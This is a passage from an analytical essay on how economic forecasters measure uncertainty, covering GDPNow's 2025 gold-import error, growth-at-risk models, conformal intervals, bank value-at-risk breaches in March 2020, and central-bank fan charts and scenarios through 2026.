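On 28 February 2025 GDPNow's estimate for the first quarter fell from growth of 2.3 percent to a contraction of 1.5 percent. Pendered (2025), in *GDPNow*, attributes most of the alarm over this drop to gold. Owners were moving bars into the United States ahead of possible tariffs, and gold imports rose from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January. BEA subtracts imports when it computes GDP because total spending already includes them, so the purchase of an imported car adds nothing on net. Moving gold between vaults isn't spending on consumption or investment, but GDPNow still subtracted the gold imports.

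Patrick Higgins, who developed GDPNow, released a version without gold on 6 March. He had changed the code in the middle of a quarter only once before, in 2020. Faster data could have revealed the problem earlier. Swiss customs figures, which often come out a week or more before the early US trade report, showed gold exports to the United States of $17.2 billion in January, compared with under $0.4 billion a year before. Higgins (2025) explains in *The Switch* that GDPNow doesn't use these figures because they don't come from US government sources. The early trade report doesn't separate out gold, so the model now ignores the part of that report that might include it.

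Gold explains only part of the error. GDPNow's final nowcast was −2.7 percent, or −1.5 percent without gold, and the first official figure was −0.3 percent. *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (Higgins, 2025) attributes the largest remaining miss to inventories. GDPNow estimated that they added 0.3 points to growth, while BEA estimated 2.25, partly because its staff adjusted the March figure to allow for the surge in imports, a judgment that a model can't easily predict. Nowcasts also differed from each other. In mid-April the New York Fed's was about 2.6 percent, nearly three points above the gold-adjusted GDPNow's −0.1 percent, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *GDPNow* (2025).

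Later in the year, a government shutdown interrupted the data. GDPNow's estimate of growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 was above 5 percent at one point, based on data that investingLive's *Atlanta Fed Q4 GDPNow 3.6% vs 3.7% prior* (2026) calls shutdown-affected. The final estimate was 3.0 percent, and BEA later put growth at 0.5 percent.

The war and oil shock of 2026 caused smaller errors. For the first quarter, which included one month of war, GDPNow's growth forecast was 1.2 percent and most economists expected 2.2 or 2.3 percent, according to Rummell (2026), in *GDP rebounds for early 2026 but falls short of expectations*. The first official figure was 2.0 percent, which BEA (2026) then revised down to 1.6 percent, halfway between GDPNow's forecast and the first estimate. For the second quarter, the New York Fed's nowcast was 2.8 percent at the end of April and GDPNow's was 2.5 percent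 on 25 June. Official growth was 2.2 percent. These results are reassuring, but the test was mild because the oil shock did not cause American output to collapse.

Revisions to official GDP growth can be larger than the nowcast's error. GDPNow's final estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.3 percent, and BEA's first figure was 3.4 percent. Four weeks later, BEA raised its figure to 4.3 percent (Chinn 2026, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*).

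### What the error bands cover

The New York Fed publishes two ranges around its growth estimate, which should contain actual growth with 50 and 68 percent probability. Almuzara and colleagues state that the ranges reflect estimation uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the model's weights exactly, and filtering uncertainty, which comes from not observing its factors directly. The ranges leave out the possibility that the model has the wrong structure, for example because it lacks a Covid factor or mishandles gold imports.

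In the reconstruction of 2020, the 68 percent band for second-quarter growth was 2.9 points wide at the start, about 6.5 points after the April re-estimation, and 2.8 points by the end. The final band ran from about −38 to −35.2 percent and missed the first official figure of −32.9. Although this was the worst quarter on record, the band was slightly narrower than one from the calm economy of early July 2024, which ran from 0.3 to 3.3 percent, according to investingLive's *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast growth estimate for Q2 growth falls* (2024). In the third quarter of 2020, the final band was 2.7 points wide and the miss was 8.2 points.

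The next ten quarters, up to early 2023, allow a rough check. If the final bands were about 3 points wide, as in 2024, they contained the first official figure in only four quarters, when well-calibrated bands would have contained it in about seven. The actual bands may have been somewhat wider, but they would have needed to be more than 5 points wide to contain it in seven.

GDPNow has no probability band. Its chart shows a range of professional forecasts, and users who want an error margin have to rely on the model's track record. Between 2011 and mid-2025, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the final nowcast was 1.17 points. Because this figure is calculated from past errors, it has the same weakness as the models the nowcast was supposed to improve on. It also covers only the current quarter, and a band of this kind shrinks toward zero as data arrive, even though uncertainty about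 the following year may be growing.

Higgins has tried to make the nowcast's margin of error depend on current conditions. In May 2025 he related past nowcast errors, excluding the first three quarters of 2020, to the gap between the ten highest and ten lowest forecasts in the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters. That gap had widened sharply after the tariff announcements. With the gap that wide, a nowcast made 80 days before the release would be expected to miss by 0.92 points more than if forecasters had agreed as closely as they did between 2014 and 2019.

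## Predicting the range of outcomes from current signals

Some broader models work on a similar principle to Higgins's idea of widening GDPNow's margin of error when professional forecasters disagree. Economists fit these models to past data, but today's signals, such as credit spreads, directly change the predicted range. The range can therefore widen before any forecast has failed, which a GARCH model doesn't allow. But past episodes still determine how much a given signal changes the range, and a new kind of shock may not follow the same pattern.

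### Growth-at-risk

Growth-at-risk is an estimate of how bad growth could be in, for example, the worst 5 percent of outcomes, given current conditions. The International Monetary Fund and many central banks have adopted the version in *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019), which measures financial conditions with the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI). The index combines 105 series on money markets, bonds, shares and banks, and a higher reading means that credit is scarcer or more expensive. The economists' 2018 summary for Liberty Street Economics, also titled *Vulnerable Growth*, reports that the index and GDP growth are largely unrelated in normal times but move strongly in opposite directions in downturns.

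An ordinary regression fits a line for average growth. A quantile regression fits a line that a chosen share $\tau$ of the outcomes falls below:

$$Q_\tau(y_{t+4})=\alpha_\tau+\beta_\tau\,\text{GDP}_t+\gamma_\tau\,\text{NFCI}_t$$

Here $y_{t+4}$ is growth over the next four quarters, and each $\tau$ has its own three constants. The line for $\tau=0.05$ minimizes a total penalty, which adds 0.95 for every point by which an outcome falls below the line and 0.05 for every point by which one exceeds it. Suppose 5 of 100 outcomes lie below the line. Raising the line by one point would add $5\times0.95=4.75$ to the penalty and subtract $95\times0.05=4.75$, so moving it would not reduce the total. If only 3 outcomes lay below, raising the line would add 2.85 and subtract 4.85, so the line would move up.

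The slope $\gamma_\tau$ is large and negative for the low quantiles and close to zero for the high ones. Tight conditions go with both lower average growth and higher volatility, and in the upper tail these two effects cancel. A toy forecast with a normal distribution shows how:

| Financial conditions | Mean | Standard deviation | 5 percent quantile | 95 percent quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 5.8 |
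| Tight | 1.0 | 2.9 | −3.8 | 5.8 |

With tight conditions, growth over the next year has a one-in-twenty chance of being −3.8 percent or worse. The chance of growth above 5.8 percent is still one in twenty. The gap between these two quantiles has widened from 6.6 to 9.6 points, entirely because the lower one has fallen. The index of Jurado and colleagues treats good and bad surprises alike, so it would show the rise in uncertainty but not its direction.

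To get a complete density forecast, the economists fit a skewed distribution with fat tails through four of the estimated quantiles. This step appears in their draft from three years earlier, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone's *Vulnerable Growth* (2016). They tested several signals, and the predicted range was most sensitive to the overall index, followed by share price volatility, credit spreads and the gap between long and short interest rates. Liberty Street Economics reports that the procedure's probabilities would have matched the outcomes well if it had been run in real time over the previous two decades.

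However, the 5 percent line is based on little data. The NFCI begins in 1973, so it covers 188 quarters through the end of 2019, and only about nine of them should fall below the line. Those quarters come mostly from a few recessions.

The New York Fed publishes monthly estimates from a related model for growth, unemployment and inflation. The model combines private forecasts with a European Central Bank index of financial stress, and uses only data available at each date. The distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of its estimates directly measures uncertainty as a range of outcomes. According to the New York Fed's *Outlook-at-Risk*, in November 2019 there was a 10 percent chance that average growth over the next four quarters would be below −0.1 percent. GDP at the end of 2020 was about 1 percent below its level a year earlier, so the outcome was in the worst tenth of those predicted,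 which should happen once in ten years. A four-quarter average is a lenient test for 2020, though, because the rebound offset most of the collapse.

### Whether financial conditions add information

The main objection to growth-at-risk is that financial conditions may add little information beyond what other data provide. In *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) extracted one factor from economic and financial series together, and a second from what remained in the financial series. The second factor added almost nothing to forecasts of the distribution of GDP growth. Their explanation is that investors price the risk only once they see it, so spreads jump when output falls, not before. A model that already has current economic data would therefore gain little from the spreads.

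They also looked for individual variables that predict volatility. In US data, the only convincing one was the spread between top-rated corporate bonds and government bonds. A rise of one standard deviation in the spread was associated with 10 to 30 percent more volatility in GDP growth, though the effect could be close to zero. Across 13 advanced economies, the important variables differed from country to country, and sometimes the same variable had opposite effects. Implied volatility did best on average, but a rise of one standard deviation was associated with only about 6 percent more volatility in growth. At that rate, a rise of eight standard deviations would make growth only about 60 percent more volatile.

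In a comment published with the paper, the economist Mark Gertler accepted the forecasting result but interpreted it narrowly. Because the test removes everything that finance and the real economy share, it measures only whether finance provides a warning of its own. Finance could still matter for the economy without providing one, since most theories describe the two weakening each other at the same time. Gertler also pointed out that credit and spreads move at different times. In historical data, credit starts to boom roughly three years before a financial crisis, while spreads begin to rise only about a year before, so an index that mixes the two is hard to interpret.

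European evidence is more favorable to the approach. In *Macro-at-Risk in the euro area*, Chahad, Mogliani and colleagues started from about 350 indicators and tested forecasts one, four and eight quarters ahead. Financial conditions helped predict growth at short horizons, while foreign developments and uncertainty indicators were more useful further ahead. Models that combined several kinds of indicator almost always beat those with a single kind. However, each indicator's usefulness changed over time, and the economists recommend checking performance regularly.

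Chuliá, Garrón and Uribe found the same instability in a daily US measure that draws on financial and real indicators. The weights that would have forecast best in the financial crisis differed clearly from the best weights in the Covid-19 recession. This is a serious problem for policymakers in a new crisis, who have only the weights from the last one.

### Growth-at-risk in early 2020

Plagborg-Møller and colleagues ran their model with the data available on the first working days of February, March and April 2020. Without financial data, the predicted distributions hardly moved. With financial data, the distributions for the first two quarters shifted toward lower growth, but only in the April run, and none came close to the scale of the collapse. The financial series had begun to signal trouble in late February, days before several US states took drastic measures.

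Financial data helped more in this episode than in 2008 because on 1 April 2020 they were the only information the model had about March. By January 2009, a forecaster estimating growth for the last quarter of 2008 already had economic data for October and November, and December's market data merely confirmed them.

Quarterly models also weaken a sudden signal by averaging it. If financial stress jumps in the last 10 of a quarter's 60 trading days, the quarterly average rises by only a sixth of the jump. Ferrara, Mogliani and Sahuc (2021), in *High-Frequency Monitoring of Growth-at-Risk*, avoid this by weighting each of the last 60 days separately, with weights that follow a smooth curve estimated from the data. They update their estimate of the 10 percent quantile of current-quarter growth in the euro area every day, using two financial indexes, a monthly business survey and past growth.

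Their measure had a good record before the pandemic. It began falling rapidly on 1 July 2011, a quarter before the euro area entered recession. In tests on 2010–2019, its forecasts of the 10 percent quantile made within 20 working days of the quarter's end scored 36 to 40 percent better than those of a simple model of past growth. At 40 or 60 days the advantage shrank to about 12 percent, and the forecast of the whole distribution was slightly worse than the simple model's. So most of the gain came from measuring current conditions faster.

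In 2020 the measure barely moved until late February, and it first fell significantly when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March. By the end of April it had reached −6 percent, a level that growth should fall below only one time in ten. The first official figure for the second quarter was −12.1 percent, a fall twice as deep. EuroCoin, a monthly indicator of euro area growth built mainly on economic data, did much worse. It was −0.13 percent at the end of April and never fell below −0.64 percent.

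Ferrara and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the nature of the shock. Businesses closed, but the European Central Bank's emergency bond purchases limited financial stress, which is the model's main source of information about the economy. The American data had the same problem, since Ng's main financial factor looked no worse than it had in October 2008. When a central bank calms markets, the predicted range of growth narrows even if shops stay closed.

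De Santis and Van der Veken are more optimistic. In *Forecasting macroeconomic risk in real time*, they argue that after an unforeseen shock such as Covid-19, financial variables give policymakers timely warning of how severe the crisis will be. The records above support their claim about timing better than the one about severity. A daily measure that turned on 11 March was weeks ahead of the official data, but it was wrong about the size of the fall by a factor of two.

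The same daily approach also detected higher risk after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. VoxEU's *High-frequency macroeconomic risk measures in the wake of the war in Ukraine* reports that the 10 percent quantile for euro area growth in the first quarter of 2022 fell from −0.02 percent on 1 February to −0.90 percent on 28 March. Such a model is far better suited to a moderate war shock that reached Europe partly through financial markets than to a lockdown.

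Adding the pandemic to the data distorts a quantile regression much as it distorts a VAR. When Chahad and colleagues extended their data from 2019 to mid-2021, a few observations dominated the new estimates. They therefore dropped the first three quarters of 2020 when estimating and scoring the growth models. Their good results for growth thus don't show how the models would perform in a collapse like that one, and they think such models are unlikely to correctly anticipate the effects of pandemics or geopolitical events.

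### Neural networks that forecast the variance

A quantile regression assumes a straight-line link between signal and quantile. A neural network can learn a curved one, and can draw on hundreds of signals at once. Goulet Coulombe, Frenette and Klieber (2023), in *From Reactive to Proactive Volatility Modeling with Hemisphere Neural Networks*, built a network for economic forecasting with two branches. Both branches start from the same processed inputs, but one produces the forecast $\mu_t$ and the other its variance $\sigma_t^2$. Training adjusts them together to minimize

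$$\sum_t\left[\frac{(y_t-\mu_t)^2}{\sigma_t^2}+\log\sigma_t^2\right]$$

The first term penalizes errors that are large relative to the predicted variance, and the second penalizes a large variance. If the forecast misses by 3, the loss is 9 with a predicted standard deviation of 1 and 3.2 with a standard deviation of 3. If the forecast misses by 0.5, the losses are 0.25 and 2.2, respectively. The network therefore learns to predict a high variance only in conditions where the forecast tends to miss by a lot.

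A large network can undermine this by overfitting past data. If the forecast branch reproduces every past value, the errors vanish and the variance branch learns to predict no uncertainty. The economists prevent this by fixing in advance how much of the variation the variance branch must account for. They then correct the variance using forecast errors from blocks of data held out of training.

The design is meant to separate anticipating volatility from reacting to it. If credit spreads or new orders usually moved before large errors, the variance branch can raise its estimate before the next error arrives. If no input moved beforehand, the branch can still respond to large recent movements in the series itself, much as GARCH does. An economist can tell the two apart by checking whether the predicted variance rose before or after the errors. In January 2020, before the pandemic shock, neither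 the VIX nor the official data showed anything unusual, so a network trained on such inputs had no signal that would widen its range.

Flexibility can also hurt forecasts when data are scarce. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a paper on growth-at-risk and the deliberations of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, uses 123 predictors and a few hundred quarters of data. With so many predictors, an unrestricted quantile regression fits the past but has no forecasting value. The paper therefore shrinks all the weights toward zero, and it cites earlier work in which a regression of this kind forecast as well as deep neural networks on the same data.

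A VAR can also let current data change the range of outcomes it predicts. In Ferreira and colleagues' model, last quarter's growth, inflation and credit spread affect the volatility and skewness of the next shocks, which in turn affect the economy. The researchers compared this model with a version without these links. During the pandemic, the full model's log score for US output was 1,108 points higher over five quarters, an average of 222 points a quarter. A gap that large can arise only if the restricted version gave practically no probability to some of the outcomes that occurred, so it mainly shows how badly that version failed and is weaker evidence that the full model did well.

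### Why tree-based models stop at the edge of the data

Many machine-learning forecasts use decision trees. A tree sorts past months into groups of similar months through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether weekly jobless claims were above 500,000. Its forecast for a new month is the average outcome in that month's group. A random forest averages the forecasts of many trees.

A random forest predicts by averaging the outcomes of past months that its trees group with the current one, so its prediction cannot fall outside the range of those outcomes. Before April 2020, the largest monthly fall in US payrolls was about 2 million jobs, so a forest trained on monthly job changes up to then could not have predicted April's fall, which was ten times as large. Weekly unemployment claims of 3.3 million would not have helped, because the trees would have grouped them with claims of 650,000.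 A forest can also estimate uncertainty by taking percentiles of the past outcomes in those groups, but none of these can be worse than the worst past month.

Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021) examined this in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, using a large set of British data. They found that modeling nonlinear relationships was the most promising way to forecast during the pandemic, but not with every method. Ordinary trees and forests could not extrapolate, while versions with a linear component could. In one such design, the trees use current conditions to choose the weights of a linear equation that makes the forecast. If claims reach five times their previous record, the forecast can also go far beyond its past range.

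A linear model may also overshoot. The New York Fed's reconstructed nowcast, which is essentially linear, gave an impossible estimate for the second quarter of 2020. As with the two rules for jobless claims, data from ordinary recessions cannot show what shape the relationship takes outside their range, so the model's designer must choose one.

### Intervals that widen after a miss

Conformal prediction can put a range around any forecast without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. In its basic form, the forecaster collects past errors, finds the size that 90 percent of them stayed below, and sets the range at the new forecast plus or minus that amount. The range will contain the outcome 90 percent of the time if future errors resemble past ones, an assumption that fails in a new kind of shock.

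In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2021) dropped that assumption. Their method changes the miss rate it aims for after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the desired miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to set the current range, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if not. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly $\alpha_t$ changes. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.02$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.018, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.002. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate at one in ten.

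The guarantee holds for any data, even data chosen to make the method fail. The total change in $\alpha_t$ equals $\gamma$ times the excess of expected over actual misses, and $\alpha_t$ can't fall far below zero, because once it is negative the range is infinitely wide and cannot miss. The average miss rate must therefore approach 10 percent. With $\gamma=0.02$ and ten years of monthly data, it can't exceed about 15 percent.

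This guarantee covers only the average, so every miss could fall in the months that matter. Suppose errors normally have a standard deviation of 1, and shocks of 17, 70 and 20 hit in March, April and May 2020, the sizes that Lenza and Primiceri estimated. The range is ±1.6 in March and widens after each miss, to about ±1.7 in April and ±1.9 in May. All three outcomes fall far outside it. With 300 earlier months in the record, three misses in a row would barely lower the method's average coverage.

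A faster setting, $\gamma=0.1$, overreacts. The range for April is still only about ±2.6, but the April miss pushes $\alpha_t$ below zero, and the range is infinite from May to December. An infinite range always contains the outcome, so it is useless to a policymaker. The method works better with daily data, where it can adjust to dozens of outcomes within a few months.

### Language models and tests on 2020

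A model that reads text might pick up signals that no financial index contains. By February 2020, newspapers had been reporting for weeks on a lockdown in China, and a large language model could in principle use such reports to widen its forecast range for output. Testing this on 2020 is unreliable, though. If a researcher gave a model released in 2024 the news up to February 2020 and asked for the range of US unemployment in April, the model's training text would almost certainly include the answer, 14.7 percent. A wide range would then reflect the model's memory of the outcome rather than a forecast from the news.

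In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that language models could reproduce the exact values of major economic indicators from their training period. Telling the models to use only information from before a certain date did not prevent this. Hiding names and dates did not reliably work either, because the models could often infer them from context.

Pretrained time-series models, which learn general patterns from huge collections of data series and then forecast new ones, have a less obvious version of the problem. TimesFM, which Google released in 2024, was trained partly on search interest between 2007 and 2022. Even if researchers exclude payrolls from the training data of a model like this, the data still contain thousands of series that plunge or soar in March 2020 and then partly return to earlier levels. Given payrolls up to April 2020, the model may predict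 a rebound because it learned that pattern from other series.

A test without hindsight needs a shock that came after the model's training data ended, a model without internet access, and a forecast that someone recorded at the time or can reproduce with the same version. The tariffs of April 2025 can be used to test a model trained on data up to the end of 2024, and the war and oil shock of 2026 to test one trained up to the end of 2025. Each new version learns from more recent data, so the newest models always have the shortest period on which to test them. Both shocks were also milder than the one in 2020, so a model could forecast well in both and still fail in another shock that severe.

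Passing would also be weak evidence that the predicted range is accurate. Suppose a model's 5 percent quantile is too optimistic, and growth falls below it 10 percent of the time. If quarters are independent, the model has a 39 percent chance of at most one such miss in five years (20 quarters), compared with 74 percent for a perfectly calibrated model.

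## Official error bands, bank risk models and scenarios

Central banks set interest rates, and supervisors set bank capital requirements, partly by estimating how widely outcomes could vary. They usually base that estimate on past forecast errors or losses. When a new kind of shock arrives, officials can publish a range they no longer trust, or describe what might happen without saying how likely it is.

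### The Federal Reserve's bands

Four times a year, Federal Reserve policymakers publish projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. The Fed's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) gives the median, the full range, and a "central tendency" that leaves out the three highest and three lowest projections. The range and central tendency show how much the policymakers disagree, but the policymakers could all be wrong together. The Fed therefore draws a band around the median that should contain the outcome about 70 percent of the time.

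*Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) explains how Fed staff calculate the band. The staff collect forecasts that government agencies and private economists made over the past twenty years. They compute each forecaster's root-mean-square error at each horizon, then average these errors across forecasters. The band is the median projection plus or minus this average.

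In December 2019, Federal Reserve policymakers' median projection for growth in 2020 was 2.0 percent. If the typical error at that horizon was 1.6 percentage points, the error band ran from 0.4 to 3.6 percent. The band's width is based on forecast errors from a twenty-year window. Each year one error enters the window and one leaves, so the width had barely changed from a year earlier, and events in early 2020 could not affect it. The Fed skipped its March projections, and when it published again in June, the window still ended in 2019. Policymakers then expected output to shrink by 6.5 percent over the year, but the band around that figure was about as wide as in a calm year.

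The policymakers also rate uncertainty as higher than, lower than or similar to its average over the past twenty years. Reifschneider and Tulip consider the bands a reasonable guide, especially alongside these ratings. But the ratings don't change the width of the bands, and "higher" could mean a band a tenth wider or five times as wide.

Output fell by 1.1 percent over 2020, in figures that the Federal Reserve (2024) published later. The December 2019 projection had therefore missed by 3.1 points. If this error replaces one of 1.6 points in the window, the new typical error is

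$$\sqrt{\frac{19\times1.6^2+3.1^2}{20}}\approx1.7$$

so adding 2020 to the window widens the band by only about 7 percent. The June 2020 projection missed by 5.4 points in the other direction, because the rebound was much stronger than policymakers expected. If the typical error for a June forecast of the same year had been 1.3 points, and other forecasters missed by as much, it would rise to about 1.75. A forecast made halfway through a year would then look slightly less certain than one made the previous December. Under the twenty-year rule, these errors stay in the window until 2040 and then drop out.

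The financial crisis had a similar delayed effect. Reifschneider and Tulip found that estimated uncertainty about economic activity and interest rates was considerably greater in 2017 than before the crisis, while estimated uncertainty about inflation had hardly changed. The next big forecast error was in inflation. In December 2020 the median projection for 2021 was 1.8 percent, but prices rose by more than 5 percent.

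### Keeping, dropping or explaining the errors

The European Central Bank (ECB, 2024), by contrast, excluded outliers from the financial crisis when it compared the errors in its recent growth projections with its average error from 1999 to 2019. ECB staff also adjust past errors for outliers when they calculate the 30, 60 and 90 percent bands around their projections.

Leaving out extreme errors keeps one extraordinary year from distorting the bands for decades, but the bands then describe only ordinary years. Suppose a central bank has 26 years of errors, drops two extreme ones, and draws a band that contains 90 percent of the rest. If extreme years always fall outside the band, the band contains only $0.9\times24/26$, or 83 percent, of all outcomes. In a separate review of its inflation errors, the ECB acknowledged that several shocks since 2019 lay outside the historical distributions.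 In those years its staff began to publish alternative scenarios to give a better sense of the uncertainty.

In its first Forecast Evaluation Report, the Bank of England found that its forecast errors after Covid-19 were historically large, but that changes in energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, along with other global factors, explained much of the peak error in inflation. Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, cites the report in the speech *Central reservations* and argues that it makes little sense to blame a forecast for not predicting the invasion.

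That is a fair defense of the model, but it does little to justify a narrow error band. A household deciding in 2021 whether to fix its mortgage rate was exposed to energy prices too, so errors that economists could explain afterwards were still part of the uncertainty it faced.

### Counting the breaches of bank risk models

A bank's trading desk makes a profit or loss every day, so its risk model can be tested more often than a forecast of quarterly GDP. Banks estimate their value-at-risk, the loss they should exceed on only a small share of days. Under the international rules in force in 2020, supervisors tested models at the 99 percent level over one day, so losses should exceed a good model's estimate on about 2.5 of every 250 trading days.

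Up to four breaches had no consequence. Five or more raised the multiplier that turned value-at-risk into required capital from 3 to a maximum of 4, reached at ten breaches. If breaches are independent, an accurate model would have five or more in about 11 percent of years, but eight or more in only about 0.4 percent.

Many banks set the limit by historical simulation, which applies the price changes of past days to today's portfolio. For a portfolio that tracks the S&P 500, a simple version sets the limit at the third-largest daily loss of the last 250 trading days. On 21 February 2020 the limit was 2.6 percent, based on a loss in August 2019. The table shows every breach over the next month, with the limit updated daily.

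| Date in 2020 | Limit (percent) | Loss (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 25 February | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 27 February | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 5 March | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 9 March | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| 11 March | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 12 March | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| 16 March | 4.9 | 12.0 |

Losses exceeded the limit on eight of sixteen trading days, when they should have done so on about one day in a hundred. After 16 March the limit stood at 7.6 percent, and no loss exceeded it for the next year. It then fell to about 3.5 percent within a few weeks as the days of March 2020 left the window, although the market was calm throughout. Real trading desks hedge their positions, so their results didn't follow the index this closely, but many banks reported clusters of breaches in March 2020.

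Under the rules, those banks would have needed more capital just as markets were falling. In the example, the limit nearly triples and eight breaches raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.75, so this part of the capital requirement eventually rises to about 3.7 times its earlier level. A bank can avoid that increase by selling assets, which pushes prices down further.

Supervisors acted to prevent this. In April 2020 the ECB lowered another multiplier, which it sets itself, to offset the effect of the breaches. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the extra capital against a different requirement. In June the European Union changed its law so that supervisors could disregard breaches in 2020 and 2021 that didn't result from flaws in the model.

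In March 2020 the models accurately summarized the past year but failed to estimate how much a bank could lose the next day, so whether they were deficient depends on their purpose. The relief set aside the clearest evidence of that failure. Supervisors had a good reason to stop forced selling, but they could have done so and still counted the breaches against the models. After the 2008 crisis, regulators had already added a second requirement calculated from a year of severe stress, regardless of current conditions. This is more cautious in calm times, but it still assumes that the next crisis will be about as bad as the worst one on record.

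### Fan charts at the Bank of England

The Bank of England began publishing fan charts in 1996. Bands of fading color spread out from the central forecast, and the outcome should fall inside the whole fan 90 times out of 100. Policymakers started from past forecast errors, then widened, narrowed or tilted the fan according to their judgment. In principle this is better than the Fed's band, because policymakers can adjust the fan as soon as news arrives.

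In May 2020 the Bank of England replaced its central projection and fan chart with a single "illustrative scenario". It showed UK output falling by 14 percent in 2020 and growing by 15 percent in 2021 if the government kept its lockdown until early June and then eased it gradually until the end of September. Output actually fell by about 10 percent and then grew by less than 9 percent. But England had new lockdowns in November 2020 and January 2021, so the scenario's lockdown assumption did not hold, and the comparison shows little about the quality of the Bank's economic analysis.

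The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) recommended abandoning the fan charts. According to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, he thought they had "weak conceptual foundations" and that the public paid little attention to them. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* reports that he favoured scenarios because the public would learn more from them about the reasons for a policy, the risks to the forecast, and how well the policy would hold up if the economy turned out differently. The Bank accepted all twelve of his recommendations.

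Not everyone agreed. In a response that Aikman and Barwell collected in *The Bernanke Review*, Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price warned that scenario-based guidance on interest rates might make investors demand more compensation for risk on UK assets. Taylor defends the fan chart because it shows that risks can be lopsided and that point forecasts are fragile. He blames its poor reputation on how the Bank used it, saying that the central forecast and the tilt were sometimes wrong, that the chart mixed statistics of past errors with ad hoc judgments, and that the Bank had no separate tool for discussing extreme outcomes.

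### Scenarios in the energy shock of 2026

By November 2025, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2025) combined a central projection with a discussion of risks and a set of scenarios. In February 2026, the central projection showed inflation returning to the 2 percent target in April. The war in the Middle East then drove up energy prices, and inflation was 2.8 percent in April.

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) of 30 April set out three scenarios and, for only the second time in recent memory, no central projection. In Scenario A, according to Reuters (2026), oil and gas prices follow the path that futures markets imply, weak spending prevents further rounds of wage and price increases, and inflation peaks at a little over 3.5 percent at the end of 2026. Kelso (2026) reported in *Bank of England sounds warning of interest rate hikes ahead* that in Scenario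 C oil stays above $130 a barrel and inflation could reach 6.2 percent in 2027, and that the policymakers gave no view on how likely this was.

Taylor explains that Bank staff set the energy prices in Scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile of the outcomes implied by option prices, which means the options implied about a 5 percent chance of prices at least that high. But Scenario C also assumes that wages and prices respond strongly. The chance of both would be under 2 percent if that response had a one-in-three chance regardless of energy prices, and about 5 percent if an energy shock that large always triggered it.

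Taylor also objects that the three scenarios change two things at once. The Bank considered three paths for energy prices and three strengths of the wage and price response, but of the nine possible combinations it published only those where both were low, both medium or both high. Taylor shows all nine. In the first year, energy prices account for nearly all the difference between them, while the wage and price response matters mostly in the second and third years.

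The central projection returned in July with a milder and an adverse scenario. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November also has a central projection, with one scenario for stronger inflation and another for weaker demand. By then Brent crude averaged $108 a barrel and inflation was 3.5 percent. The Bank expected inflation to reach about 5 percent in mid-2027, between the peaks of Scenarios A and C.

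Readers can check the Bank's central projections against actual inflation. February's projection for April was 0.8 points too low, and July's for September was 0.4 points too low. Readers can't check the April scenarios in the same way. Inflation may well stay between A and C, but the Bank never said how likely that was.

### What a scenario leaves out

A scenario assumes something, such as oil above $130 a barrel, and works out the consequences. The assumption has no probability attached, so nobody can check the scenario by counting hits and misses, as they can with a value-at-risk limit. Economists can still test the reasoning by putting actual energy prices into the model afterwards, as the Bank did for the inflation of 2022. That tests the link between energy and inflation, but not the choice of which energy prices to consider.

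Defenders of scenarios answer that false precision is worse. When nobody knows the odds, which Knight called uncertainty, a 90 percent band may persuade people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The value-at-risk limits of February 2020 support this view, since a bank that trusted its 99 percent limit was worse off than one that admitted it didn't know the odds. Unlike bands made from past errors, scenarios can also include a shock with no precedent.

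Policymakers still have to decide, however, and their decision implies rough odds. Suppose raising interest rates does 1 unit of harm if an energy shock fades, and holding them does 4 units if it lasts. Raising rates is then better if the chance of a lasting shock is above one in five. A committee that holds rates is acting as if the chance is lower, whether or not it publishes a number. Keeping the number private avoids false precision, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the estimate against what happens.

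Scenarios also leave the public without a most likely path. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, notes that central banks use forecasts to manage market expectations as well as to make decisions. Taylor thinks scenarios cannot be used to manage expectations, and suggests publishing rough probabilities with them. He also repeats a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that when there is an odd number of scenarios, people tend to take the middle one as the forecast.

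### The IMF's bands and scenarios

In April 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) replaced the usual baseline in its *World Economic Outlook* with a "reference forecast", which assumed that the disruption from the war would fade by the middle of the year, and added scenarios in which it didn't. The reference forecast assumed an average oil price of $82 a barrel in 2026 and the adverse scenario assumed $100, according to the July *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026).

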